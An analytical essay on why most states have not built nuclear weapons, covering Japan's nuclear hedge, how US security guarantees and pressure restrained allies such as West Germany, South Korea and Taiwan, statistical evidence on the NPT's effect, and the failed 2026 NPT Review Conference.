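Japan had American protection and the ability to build its own bomb. Samuels and Schoff write in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* that several of its conservative leaders privately wanted one. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had a government legal office declare that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defense. Eisaku Sato, who took office in 1964, also supported a Japanese bomb at first, though some historians suspect he was trying to get American security guarantees.

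In January 1965, President Johnson privately assured Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that the United States would defend Japan with nuclear weapons if necessary. In December 1967 Sato announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. The next month he paired these "three non-nuclear principles" with reliance on American nuclear weapons, so that the principles wouldn't appear to rule out that protection. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. Sato shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, though he had privately called the principles "nonsense".

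Public feeling limited what any Japanese government could do. By early 1955 about 32 million of Japan's roughly 88 million people had signed a petition against nuclear weapons, according to *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard, 2026). In Rublee's terms, much of the public was persuaded and Sato conformed.

Officials also had practical reasons. Internal studies from 1968, 1970 and 1995 all found that the costs and constraints of a Japanese bomb outweighed its benefits. In 1971 Takuya Kubo, a senior defense official, argued that Japan was so small and densely populated that it would always lose more than it gained in a nuclear exchange, and so had to rely on the United States. His argument supports Mueller's view that a bomb would do little for Japan, but it also supports the security model, since Kubo was relying on an ally's bomb instead. Solingen's theory fits too, because Japan grew rich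 on trade. However, her theory predicts that Japan would make the same choice without an American guarantee, which is untested because Japan has never had to choose without one.

According to Samuels and Schoff, Japan hedges by repeatedly asking Washington to confirm its protection while maintaining the basis for its own weapons program. A 1969 foreign ministry paper said Japan would keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons whether or not it joined the NPT. Japan has since built the largest nuclear power program of any state without the bomb, including a stock of separated plutonium.

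Albessard is more skeptical. He writes that nobody can prove Japan's top leaders ever coordinated such a strategy, and that they may talk about being able to build a bomb in order to get firmer promises from Washington. He adds that Japan hasn't fully mastered some of the technologies a weapon needs and would be especially vulnerable while building one. The 1969 paper is good evidence that one ministry wanted to hedge, but it doesn't show that later governments paid for the whole plutonium program with that in mind.

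Japan's debate in 2026 is mostly about whether to allow American nuclear weapons into the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called the ban on their entry unrealistic before taking office. In October she told parliament that her government still upheld the three non-nuclear principles but that their wording in its main security documents was open to discussion, according to a Nikkei report relayed in Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). By November the government was considering an exception to the ban for emergencies, with a decision due at the end of the year, according to Jiji's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). It was also considering removing a reference to the principles from its arms-export rules, according to an Asahi Shimbun report summarized in Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference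 to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026).

An emergency exception to Japan's ban on letting nuclear weapons into the country would not be a complete break with past practice. For decades before 2010, governments ignored the likelihood that visiting American ships carried such weapons. That year the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, said that a government might have to allow a visit by a nuclear-armed American ship if Japan's security depended on it.

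Few influential Japanese openly say their country should have the bomb, although an adviser to Takaichi told reporters in December 2025 that it should. The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of Japanese officials, politicians, scholars and executives surveyed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, were opposed or unsure. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, finds that a majority were opposed. Among the public, 76 percent want to keep the three nonnuclear principles, according to Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles*.

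Govella warns that elite opinion in Japan could shift if South Korea built a bomb or the United States reduced its forces in the region. Albessard doubts that a South Korean bomb would be the main trigger, since Japan didn't respond to the Chinese and North Korean bombs by building its own. But China and North Korea aren't American allies, and a South Korean bomb would also show Japan how Washington treats an ally that builds one.

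## Security guarantees and pressure from allies

Japan and most of the other rich countries that worried forecasters in the 1960s have always had American protection when deciding whether to build a bomb. The United States gave them security guarantees, which are promises to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Such a promise could keep an ally from building a bomb in two ways, which writers often treat as one. With reassurance, the ally trusts the promise and sees no need for a bomb. With coercion, the ally wants a bomb but gives it up because its protector threatens to leave or to withhold something else it needs. If reassurance is the main reason allies go without a bomb, threatening to leave could make them more likely to build one, because it weakens their trust in the promise.

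Gene Gerzhoy made the main case for coercion in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015). He argues that a threatened ally can never fully trust a promise of protection, because it can't know what its protector will do later. To stop the ally from building a bomb, the protector has to threaten to abandon it and assure it of continued protection if it complies. This works best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's forces. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites Gerzhoy's count that twelve of twenty-seven American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. So guarantees often failed to prevent interest in the bomb, though countries in danger are more likely to get a guarantee.

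Timing helps distinguish reassurance from coercion. If reassurance matters most, an ally should start work on a bomb when its protection weakens and stop when the protection recovers. If coercion matters most, even well-protected allies may start, and they should stop soon after their protector threatens them, even if they are no safer. But timing can't explain why an ally never started, because the record would look the same whether it felt safe or expected punishment.

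### West Germany

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. In July 1956 the New York Times reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. The Eisenhower administration tried to dispel the rumor, but Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wrote to the American secretary of state that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. By December 1957 West Germany had joined France and Italy in a secret project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle canceled the project in June 1958, after returning to power in France, and West Germany didn't start another.

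In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) uses this sequence to argue that allies judge a promise mainly by the troops behind it. American soldiers in West Germany would have been in any war from the start and could have helped hold off an invasion. A growing Soviet threat doesn't explain the timing, because relations between Bonn and Moscow had been improving. Still, West Germany had a treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Miller calls this perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever made to an ally, so reassurance is fragile if a newspaper report could undermine it.

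For the next decade West Germany kept open the option of building nuclear weapons. Adenauer told Kennedy that the 1954 promise was binding only while "circumstances remain unchanged," and later governments put off signing the NPT. Gerzhoy argues that American threats ended this resistance. An important piece of his evidence is a February 1968 conversation between Walt Rostow, by then Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, who led the governing Christian Democrats in parliament. Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed.

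Lanoszka doubts that this warning was decisive. Barzel left it out of his memorandum to the chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, and Kiesinger never signed the treaty. West Germany signed in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt became chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and signing made that policy more credible. By then, the Nixon administration had mostly stopped pressing West Germany to sign. Earlier American pressure on other matters had also had limited success. The United States linked its troop levels to West German purchases of American weapons, but in the first year of one agreement it received only $267 million of a promised $1.14 billion.

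Lanoszka accepts that West German leaders felt a more diffuse pressure. Brandt feared that his country would be isolated if it refused to sign, and Kiesinger said in 1969 that there was "nothing you can do against a superpower." American threats to leave were also believable, since the United States had tried to pull its troops out of Western Europe in the first decade of the Cold War, as *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes. But by 1968 West Germany had no weapons program to give up, because de Gaulle had ended its only one ten years earlier. American pressure at most helped persuade it to formally renounce nuclear weapons.

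The West German case also raises a problem for Lanoszka's emphasis on troops. In 1967 the United States, Britain and West Germany agreed that 35,000 American military personnel would leave West Germany. Unlike the withdrawal rumored in 1956, this one was real, yet West Germany signed the NPT two years later. Lanoszka could reply that the 1967 cut was negotiated, while Adenauer had feared one that would be imposed on him.

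### South Korea

South Korea is better evidence that an ally can start a weapons program because its protection weakens. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill President Park Chung-hee, and a week later North Korea captured an American ship. Park was furious that Washington didn't retaliate, but he didn't start a nuclear program then. In 1970 the Nixon administration told him that it would withdraw one of its two infantry divisions, cutting American troops in the country from about 61,000 to 40,000. That August, Vice President Spiro Agnew said in Seoul that all American troops would leave within five years.

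Park's government set up two agencies in August 1970 to look into nuclear weapons, and in 1972 it began a weapons program called Project 890. The number of American tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons for use in battle) in South Korea had stayed about the same, which supports Lanoszka's view that troops matter more to allies than these weapons do.

In December 1974 the American embassy reported that South Korea had decided to start work on a nuclear weapon. The country was still far from a bomb, but it had arranged to get a reprocessing plant design from France, a fuel plant from Belgium and a reactor from Canada. The Ford administration threatened to cut off financing for Kori 2, a planned nuclear power plant, and pressed the suppliers to back out. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, and France later withdrew its help. By 1976 the United States had largely shut the program down.

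It is less clear whether Washington threatened to end the alliance. Ambassador Richard Sneider asked a South Korean official whether his country was prepared to jeopardize its "vital partnership" with the United States. In May 1976 Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld reportedly warned of a review of the whole relationship, but the source is a 1995 interview. Lanoszka found no document with an explicit threat to end the alliance. He puts more weight on a note by the British ambassador, to whom Sneider had described his orders. Sneider was to tell Park that the United States would cut off all economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons if South Korea went ahead.

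President Ford also promised Park in November 1974 that American troops would stay in South Korea. Jimmy Carter undid this reassurance after taking office in 1977, when he ordered all the troops withdrawn by 1982. Carter also wanted Park told that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. Lanoszka thinks this threat meant little because Carter was already planning to withdraw the troops.

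Park reportedly told an adviser in November 1976, the month of Carter's election, to develop the nuclear industry fully but "without making much noise." The next month his government founded an institute to research reprocessing. Carter eventually gave up his plan to withdraw US troops, but South Korea still violated its safeguards agreement by doing plutonium research in the early 1980s. Although there is little firm evidence of weapons work after 1976, the episode suggests that a protector loses much of its power to coerce an ally once it seems to be leaving anyway.

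American officials also overestimated how well South Koreans understood the guarantee. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington could prevent a weapons program by giving South Korea the same "nuclear umbrella" as Japan. The ambassador was baffled because the American umbrella already covered South Korea.

### Taiwan

Taiwan had a defense treaty with the United States from 1954. Its president, Chiang Kai-shek, began to doubt American protection in the 1960s, after China tested a bomb and as Washington looked likely to improve relations with Beijing. In June 1966 the American embassy reported that Chiang had overruled the general in charge of defense research, who thought an atomic weapon impractical. Taiwan started a dedicated program in 1967 and bought a research reactor from Canada that began operating in 1973. It also signed a contract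 with a West German company for a reprocessing plant, but the West German government stopped the deal after Washington objected. In late 1974 the CIA thought Taiwan would be able to make a nuclear device in about five years.

The Ford administration got Taiwan to promise not to develop nuclear weapons or acquire a national reprocessing plant. The Carter administration demanded that Taiwan send its plutonium to the United States and stop all work that could produce weapons material. Taiwan agreed, but in 1978 the United States discovered a secret uranium enrichment program and shut that down too. Taiwan's president complained that Washington treated the island "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate."

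The defense treaty ended in 1979, and in the 1980s Taiwan began building another facility for reprocessing experiments. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was secretly working for American intelligence. He defected in 1988 and revealed the reprocessing work. The United States and the IAEA shut down the facility, and Washington forced Taiwan to close its reactor by threatening to stop shipments of the heavy water the reactor needed.

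By then Washington no longer had a treaty with Taiwan that it could threaten to end, but Taiwan still depended on the United States for arms and nuclear supplies. So a protector can coerce a dependent state even without a formal guarantee, provided it knows what the state is doing. Lanoszka credits American intelligence more than economic sanctions. Taiwan had resumed suspicious work after earlier promises, and without Chang it might have got further.

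### Allies that built the bomb anyway

Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947, two years before NATO was founded. Its leaders remembered fighting Germany without American help in 1940, and Congress had ended wartime atomic cooperation in 1946. The decision therefore isn't evidence that NATO's guarantee failed to reassure Britain, though later British governments kept the bomb even with the guarantee in place.

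France is a better test, since it was already in NATO when its government began organizing work on a weapon in late 1954. The United States had recently declined to use nuclear weapons to help France in Indochina, and in 1956 it made Britain and France abandon their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. In 1959 de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether later presidents would risk American cities to keep Paris free. France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

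So reassurance failed with France, and Washington never applied enough pressure to stop either France or Britain. It could have put a lot of pressure on Britain, as Eisenhower had shown during the Suez crisis by threatening to undermine the pound. In the 1960s George Ball, Rusk's deputy at the State Department, urged Johnson to use Britain's financial weakness to make it give up nuclear weapons. Johnson refused, partly because he wanted Britain to keep up its military commitments elsewhere. France was harder to pressure. Its economy grew about twice as fast as Britain's between 1950 and 1973, and by 1965 it was exchanging its surplus dollars for gold, which put pressure on the American currency.

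Pakistan never had a guarantee as firm as West Germany's or South Korea's, and it had little reason to trust American protection. It started its weapons program in 1972, after losing a war with India. The United States cut off aid over the program in 1979 but restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan's help there. It cut off aid again in 1990, when Pakistan could probably already build a bomb. The United States put pressure on Pakistan only when it didn't need Pakistan's help with something more urgent.

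### What the statistics and the theory add

Eight states built the bomb after the United States and the Soviet Union. Four of them, Britain, France, China and North Korea, had a defense treaty with one of the superpowers at some stage of their programs. But this count is weak evidence of whether guarantees work, because it leaves out all the allies that never built the bomb.

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2014) use data on many countries and a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They find that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) compares kinds of commitment, including alliances and nuclear weapons stationed abroad. Reiter argues that a commitment can make a state less afraid that its ally will abandon it but more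 afraid that the ally will drag it into a war, so a threatened state may refuse to host foreign nuclear weapons. According to Lanoszka, Reiter also finds that stationing troops can strengthen an alliance and curb proliferation.

The wording and organization of an alliance may matter too. In *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, Neil Narang finds that states with more precise and militarily integrated alliances with a nuclear power are less likely to pursue a bomb and also spend less on defense. The lower spending suggests that these states feel safer and aren't just afraid of being punished for building a bomb.

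Other studies that Lanoszka summarizes are less favorable. One finds that having a nuclear-armed protector discourages states from advancing a nuclear program but makes little difference to whether they have one. Another finds only weak correlations between alliances and measures of proliferation. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that proliferation can shape the commitments great powers make. If Washington gives its firmest promises to the allies most tempted to build the bomb, a simple comparison will understate the promises' effectiveness.

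In *Nuclear Politics*, which covers sixteen countries, Debs and Monteiro argue that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to build the bomb. It is willing if it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally to protect it. It has the opportunity if its own conventional forces, or an ally's protection, can deter enemies from attacking before the bomb is ready. Most states either don't need a bomb or are too exposed to get one. The book's draft opens with a remark by a Brazilian navy minister who thought a Brazilian bomb would be stupid because "We have no threats."

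The theory implies that a weak alliance can be worse than none for preventing proliferation if it protects a state's nuclear program from attack but doesn't make the state feel safe. This could apply to Pakistan, which Debs and Monteiro class as a loose ally of the United States. West Germany is harder for them to explain. Miller points out that the United States shared West Germany's only serious threat and had the power to meet it, so by Debs and Monteiro's theory, West Germany shouldn't have wanted a bomb. The rumor about troops that Lanoszka describes explains why it wanted one in 1956, but his theory doesn't easily explain Norway, which refused American bases for most of the Cold War yet showed hardly any interest in a bomb. Lanoszka attributes this to Norway's domestic politics and easily defended terrain.

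These findings support the view that guarantees reduce proliferation, but most of them can't distinguish the effect of reassurance from that of coercion, since both would leave fewer allies with the bomb. The case histories suggest that reassurance does more to keep allies from starting weapons programs, and that pressure is needed once they have started. Lanoszka reaches a similar conclusion, though he thinks pressure works mainly through economic and technological dependence, and often works poorly.

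### The guarantee under strain

Donald Trump's first term was an early test of how allies respond when a president openly questions American alliances. After his election, German commentators revived the idea of a European nuclear deterrent, as Kühn and Volpe (2017) describe in *Keine Atombombe, Bitte*. But more than two years into the term, the EastWest Institute's *False Alarm?* found little sign of allies moving toward a bomb, and suggested that continued strong American troop deployments might be the reason. That would fit Lanoszka's argument that allies give more weight to troop deployments than to speeches.

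*Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Van Hooft, 2026) lists reasons why allies' doubts about American protection have grown. In early 2026 the Trump administration threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to a NATO member, and went to war with Iran without notifying its allies. It then threatened to leave NATO. Its 2026 defense strategy keeps the nuclear guarantee to Europe but expects Europeans to take over most of their own conventional defense. Van Hooft worries that a smaller American conventional role will make the nuclear guarantee less believable.

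Much of the response so far is talk, as the table shows.

| Country | Decided or under way | Under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | nuclear guarantee stays, but Europe takes over more conventional defense | leaving NATO; accepting bombs built by allies |
| France | larger arsenal and joint exercises with allies, announced in March 2026 | how far French protection would extend |
| Germany | talks with France and Britain to coordinate deterrence | a German bomb |
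| Poland | buildup of conventional forces | hosting American nuclear weapons; a Polish bomb |
| South Korea | buildup of conventional forces | hosting American nuclear weapons; a South Korean bomb |

No American ally has announced a decision to build a bomb. Van Hooft reports that building one has both public and elite support in South Korea, but public support does not reliably predict policy. South Korea's leaders would have to weigh the bomb against American protection and trade, as Park did in the 1970s. Payne (2026) writes in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?* that the question is "now 'on the table'" in Germany, and he expects the answer to depend on Russia's behavior and the American commitment to NATO.

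President Emmanuel Macron's policy of "forward deterrence" offers Europeans further reassurance. But Poles and Germans have to judge whether a French president would risk Paris for Warsaw or Berlin, the same kind of question de Gaulle put to Eisenhower about the United States. France also has a much smaller arsenal than the United States and far fewer troops in Poland and Germany.

The other mechanism, coercion, may also be weakening. *One Year In* reports that several allies expressed interest in hosting nuclear weapons or building their own in March 2025, and that the Trump administration largely ignored them. Dalton (2026) reports that some officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw again see merit in "friendly" proliferation, the idea that a few more bombs in allied hands might be useful. Officials under Eisenhower and Kennedy had considered something similar, but turned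 against it because they feared it would lead more states to build the bomb. An ally has less to lose by building a bomb if it expects Washington to tolerate it, or to abandon the ally whatever it does.

Lind and Press think vulnerable allies may soon rush to build their own arsenals unless Washington reforms its guarantees, according to the Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026). Van Hooft considers a rush unlikely, partly because it would be hard to hide, and expects more allies to hedge by making technical preparations. The most concrete change he sees is allies in Europe and Asia buying large numbers of accurate conventional missiles. These may make a bomb seem less necessary, but a country that later chose to build one would already have a means of delivering it.

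## The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nearly every allied or neutral state that gave up the idea of a bomb eventually signed the NPT, so the treaty often gets the credit for these decisions. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

The treaty came into force in March 1970, so it can't explain why Kennedy's figure for that year was too high. It doesn't explain much about 1975 either, because West Germany and Italy ratified it only in May of that year, and Japan and Switzerland did so later still. Signing may already have restrained them, but any effect the treaty had came mostly afterward.

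### What the members promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), gives the text of all eleven articles. The treaty classes members that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and all others as non-nuclear-weapon states. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. South Africa dismantled its weapons before it joined in 1991.

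Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states get them. Article II forbids all other members to make or receive nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. The ban covers all nuclear explosives, so these members couldn't lawfully carry out a "peaceful" explosion like India's.

Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also forbids members to supply those states with fissile material, or with equipment designed to produce it, unless safeguards apply to the material. The nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept inspections.

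In exchange, Article IV recognizes every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed," according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member has to describe those events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it does not need their agreement. The treaty originally ran for twenty-five years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

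The treaty sets no punishment for violations. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto. The treaty also doesn't ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can lawfully come quite close to being able to build a bomb as long as inspectors can check the material.

### Who was expected to sign

The dispute over NATO's multilateral force held up the treaty until 1966. In July 1965, the State Department's intelligence bureau still thought it unlikely that Washington and Moscow would sponsor a draft together. Its paper *Attitudes of Selected Countries on Accession to a Soviet Co-sponsored Draft Agreement* (Hughes 1965) forecast how other governments would respond if they did. The table compares those forecasts with what the governments later did.

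| Country | Expected response, July 1965 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | almost certain to join | ratified in 1969 |
| Italy | would support the treaty | signed in 1969, ratified in 1975 |
| Japan | would join quickly | signed in 1970, ratified in 1976 |
| West Germany | would fight it hard, then probably sign if many others did | signed in 1969, ratified in 1975 |
| Sweden | would stall, then probably sign | signed in 1968, ratified in 1970 |
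| Switzerland | would join, probably with conditions | signed in 1969, ratified in 1977 |
| Egypt | good chance, if sure that Israel would join | signed in 1968, ratified in 1981 |
| Israel | good chance, if sure that Egypt would join | never joined |
| India | good chance of refusal unless it got guarantees or China and Pakistan joined | never joined |
| France | might join for political gain | joined in 1992 |
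| China | would stall and demand a world conference | joined in 1992 |

The analysts were mostly right about which states would join the treaty, though Japan took much longer than they expected. They were most wrong about the superpowers, which reached a tentative agreement less than eighteen months later. They also worried that asking India to sign could start a domestic debate that ended in a decision to build the bomb.

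The UN General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The IAEA's list of the votes shows that India, France, Argentina and Brazil abstained. South Africa voted in favor but stayed out of the treaty for twenty-three years, during which it built the bomb.

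### How the treaty could hold states back

A government that would rather do without the bomb may still want one if it thinks a rival is building one. The treaty could help by giving each side some assurance that the other was not. According to the 1965 survey, Israel and Egypt each probably felt they would need a bomb if the other got one, and each might have signed if it could have been certain that the other would not build one.

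Inspections make such promises easier to believe. Even imperfect inspections are useful, because a government that can't use its declared plants for weapons has to build others in secret, which costs more, takes longer and gives foreign intelligence services something to find.

The treaty also gives other governments legal grounds to punish a member that builds a bomb. That member has broken its promise to all the others, which makes it easier for them to agree on sanctions. Governments could complain about India's test in 1974, but India had never promised not to carry one out.

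Membership can also help opponents of the bomb at home or give a government a reason to stop, as in Switzerland. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives domestic politics and better information about other states as the two main reasons for optimism about the treaty. The domestic argument seems weaker, since governments usually keep weapons programs secret and voters can't object to programs they don't know about.

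### A deal between the superpowers

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman compare the treaty to a cartel. On their account, the two superpowers made the deal with each other and then used threats and rewards to bring in everyone else. Coe and Vaynman doubt that the treaty is mainly a bargain between states with the bomb and states without it. Both superpowers wanted to stop other states, including their own allies, from getting the bomb, but a superpower that acted alone might drive an ally away or see its rival benefit. If both opposed new nuclear-armed states, each could press its allies at less risk.

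This explains why members stay although the nuclear-weapon states have done so little about disarmament under Article VI. If states never really joined in return for disarmament, the lack of it shouldn't make many of them leave. It also fits the pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, and the 1995 campaign to extend the treaty, which the United States, Britain and Russia all wanted to make indefinite. American diplomats arranged flights to New York for delegates from small Pacific islands so that they could vote.

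The collusion explanation fits the neutral countries less well. By the time the treaty opened for signature, Sweden had largely persuaded itself not to build a bomb, and neither superpower could order it to sign. Miller's objection, that American leaders had earlier been willing to share weapons with allies, also still applies. Collusion probably explains how the two governments spread the treaty better than why the United States wanted one.

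If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty's own effect is harder to identify. Heavy American pressure might lead a government both to sign the treaty and to stop its weapons work, and it would then look as if signing had caused the government to stop.

### Why comparing members with non-members misleads

Far fewer members than non-members have tried to build the bomb, but this would be true even if the treaty had no effect, because governments that don't want a bomb give up nothing by joining. This is a selection effect, since members already differed from non-members before they joined.

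Suppose there are 100 countries, of which 10 want the bomb and 90 don't. Almost all of the 90 join the treaty, but only two of the 10 do. Half of the countries that want the bomb start a weapons program, whether or not they have joined.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Don't want the bomb | 88 | 2 |
| Want the bomb | 2 | 8 |
| Start a weapons program | 1 | 4 |
| Share that start one | 1.1% | 40% |

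The treaty has prevented no programs, even though non-members are thirty-six times as likely as members to start one. There would be five programs with or without it. A fair comparison includes only the countries that want the bomb, and half of those start a program whether or not they are members.

The 1965 survey suggests that this happened to some extent. The analysts expected Canada, Italy and Japan to join readily, and they also thought these countries had little or no interest in a bomb of their own.

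CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why the real data are harder to interpret than this example. Some governments never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined reluctantly, because of pressure from allies or the promise of nuclear technology, and then found that inspections hindered them. In other countries, leaders who wanted the bomb inherited a treaty that earlier leaders had signed. Iran, which ratified under the Shah in 1970, nine years before the revolution, may be one of these. The treaty would make no difference to the first group but might restrain the others, and the groups are hard to tell apart because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

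Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They counted thirteen earlier statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In their own study, they estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given what they could measure about it. They then matched country-years (one country in one year) that looked very similar except that one country had joined and the other hadn't. In the example, this would mean comparing the two members that want the bomb with the eight non-members that want it.

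Researchers estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. They also found that membership lowered the chance of getting the bomb.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's method assumes that the variables they measured capture how much each government wanted a bomb. If two countries look alike on those variables but only one secretly wants a weapon, matching them doesn't remove the selection effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, and calculated that any factor they missed would need a large effect to reverse their result. Selection could also bias a simple comparison in the other direction, making the treaty look less effective than it was, if the United States pushed hardest for signatures from the countries most tempted by the bomb.

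CSIS considers this estimate the most credible statistical answer so far, but thinks a definite answer may be impossible because nobody can assign countries to a treaty at random. Weapons programs are also so rare that recoding a handful of them can change a result. The estimate is good evidence that the treaty had some effect, but the sixfold figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

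### Whether compliance depends on compliance

Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* examines why few members have broken the treaty, even though it asks governments to give up a powerful weapon in return for vague promises and has weak means of enforcement. In the book's chapter *Compliance*, Kaplow (2022) argues that each member is willing to comply only as long as the others do. Members can't be sure how many others will keep their word, so they judge by the recent record. They are more likely to comply after years with few violations, and widespread cheating would make them more likely to cheat.

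Kaplow supports this with the history of Japan's thinking about the bomb and with statistical tests on weapons programs in member states. Kaplow (2014) had already found strong support for the same idea in data on violations. The idea explains how the treaty could become more effective over time, although its terms hardly changed.

The evidence has a weakness similar to the selection effect, because a calmer world would produce few violations year after year even if governments ignored the record. Kaplow's theory also implies that a good record, which keeps members loyal, could unravel if enough of them cheated at once. The worst violation so far didn't have that effect, as no other member followed North Korea out of the treaty.

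### Members that worked on the bomb

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and Libya in 1975, but both worked on nuclear weapons while they were members. Inspectors missed both programs until the Gulf War exposed Iraq's and Libya revealed its own in 2003.

Before 1991, inspectors mostly checked that declared nuclear material was still where it was supposed to be. Iraq did some of its secret work close to buildings they were visiting. After the Gulf War, the IAEA's governing board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites. Inspectors also began to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of hidden nuclear work. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a state reports much more of its nuclear activity and opens more places to inspection at short notice.

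The protocol is voluntary, which limits its use against the governments that worry others most. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

North Korea was an early test of the tougher inspections. It had joined the treaty in 1985 but didn't bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium work didn't match their measurements, and in early 1993 they asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for energy aid. In January 2003, after that deal collapsed, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served nearly all of its notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear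 device in 2006.

Inspectors caught North Korea cheating, but other governments couldn't agree on a punishment strong enough to stop it. The treaty's withdrawal clause also let the country keep the reactor and the skills it had acquired while a member.

CSIS points out that no country has managed to produce a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its safeguards. This is an achievement, but a smaller one than it sounds, because India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out of the treaty while they built their weapons, and North Korea left before it tested. War stopped Iraq's program, and Libya's was doing badly for other reasons. The best argument for safeguards is that they made both countries work in secret, which slowed them down and made them more dependent on the black market.

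### The treaty in late 2026

The treaty's members hold a conference about every five years to review it, and usually judge its success by whether they all agree on a final document. PassBlue's *Will the NPT Review End Successfully* (2026) counts six failures in the first ten conferences. The eleventh, held in New York from April 27 to May 22, 2026, also failed. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had failed too, and according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), this was the first time three in a row had failed.

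The immediate dispute was over a draft sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on criticizing Iran by name. Iran refused to accept this and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and never put the draft to a decision.

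The two previous review conferences also failed over regional disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concludes that review conferences shouldn't focus on regional issues, even if they can't ignore them.

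Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks the focus on Iran hides how weak the draft was. The nuclear-weapon states had removed most of the specific commitments on disarmament, including mild requests for more transparency, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The remaining text called for "constructive dialogue." The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists other deletions, including references to no first use and to a successor to New START.

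The five cooperate on this point, as Coe and Vaynman would expect. But collusion also requires them to act together against new nuclear-armed states, and their cooperation there is weaker. Russia pushed to delete a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, and the five couldn't agree about Iran.

Six months later, the divisions remained in disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), a review for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

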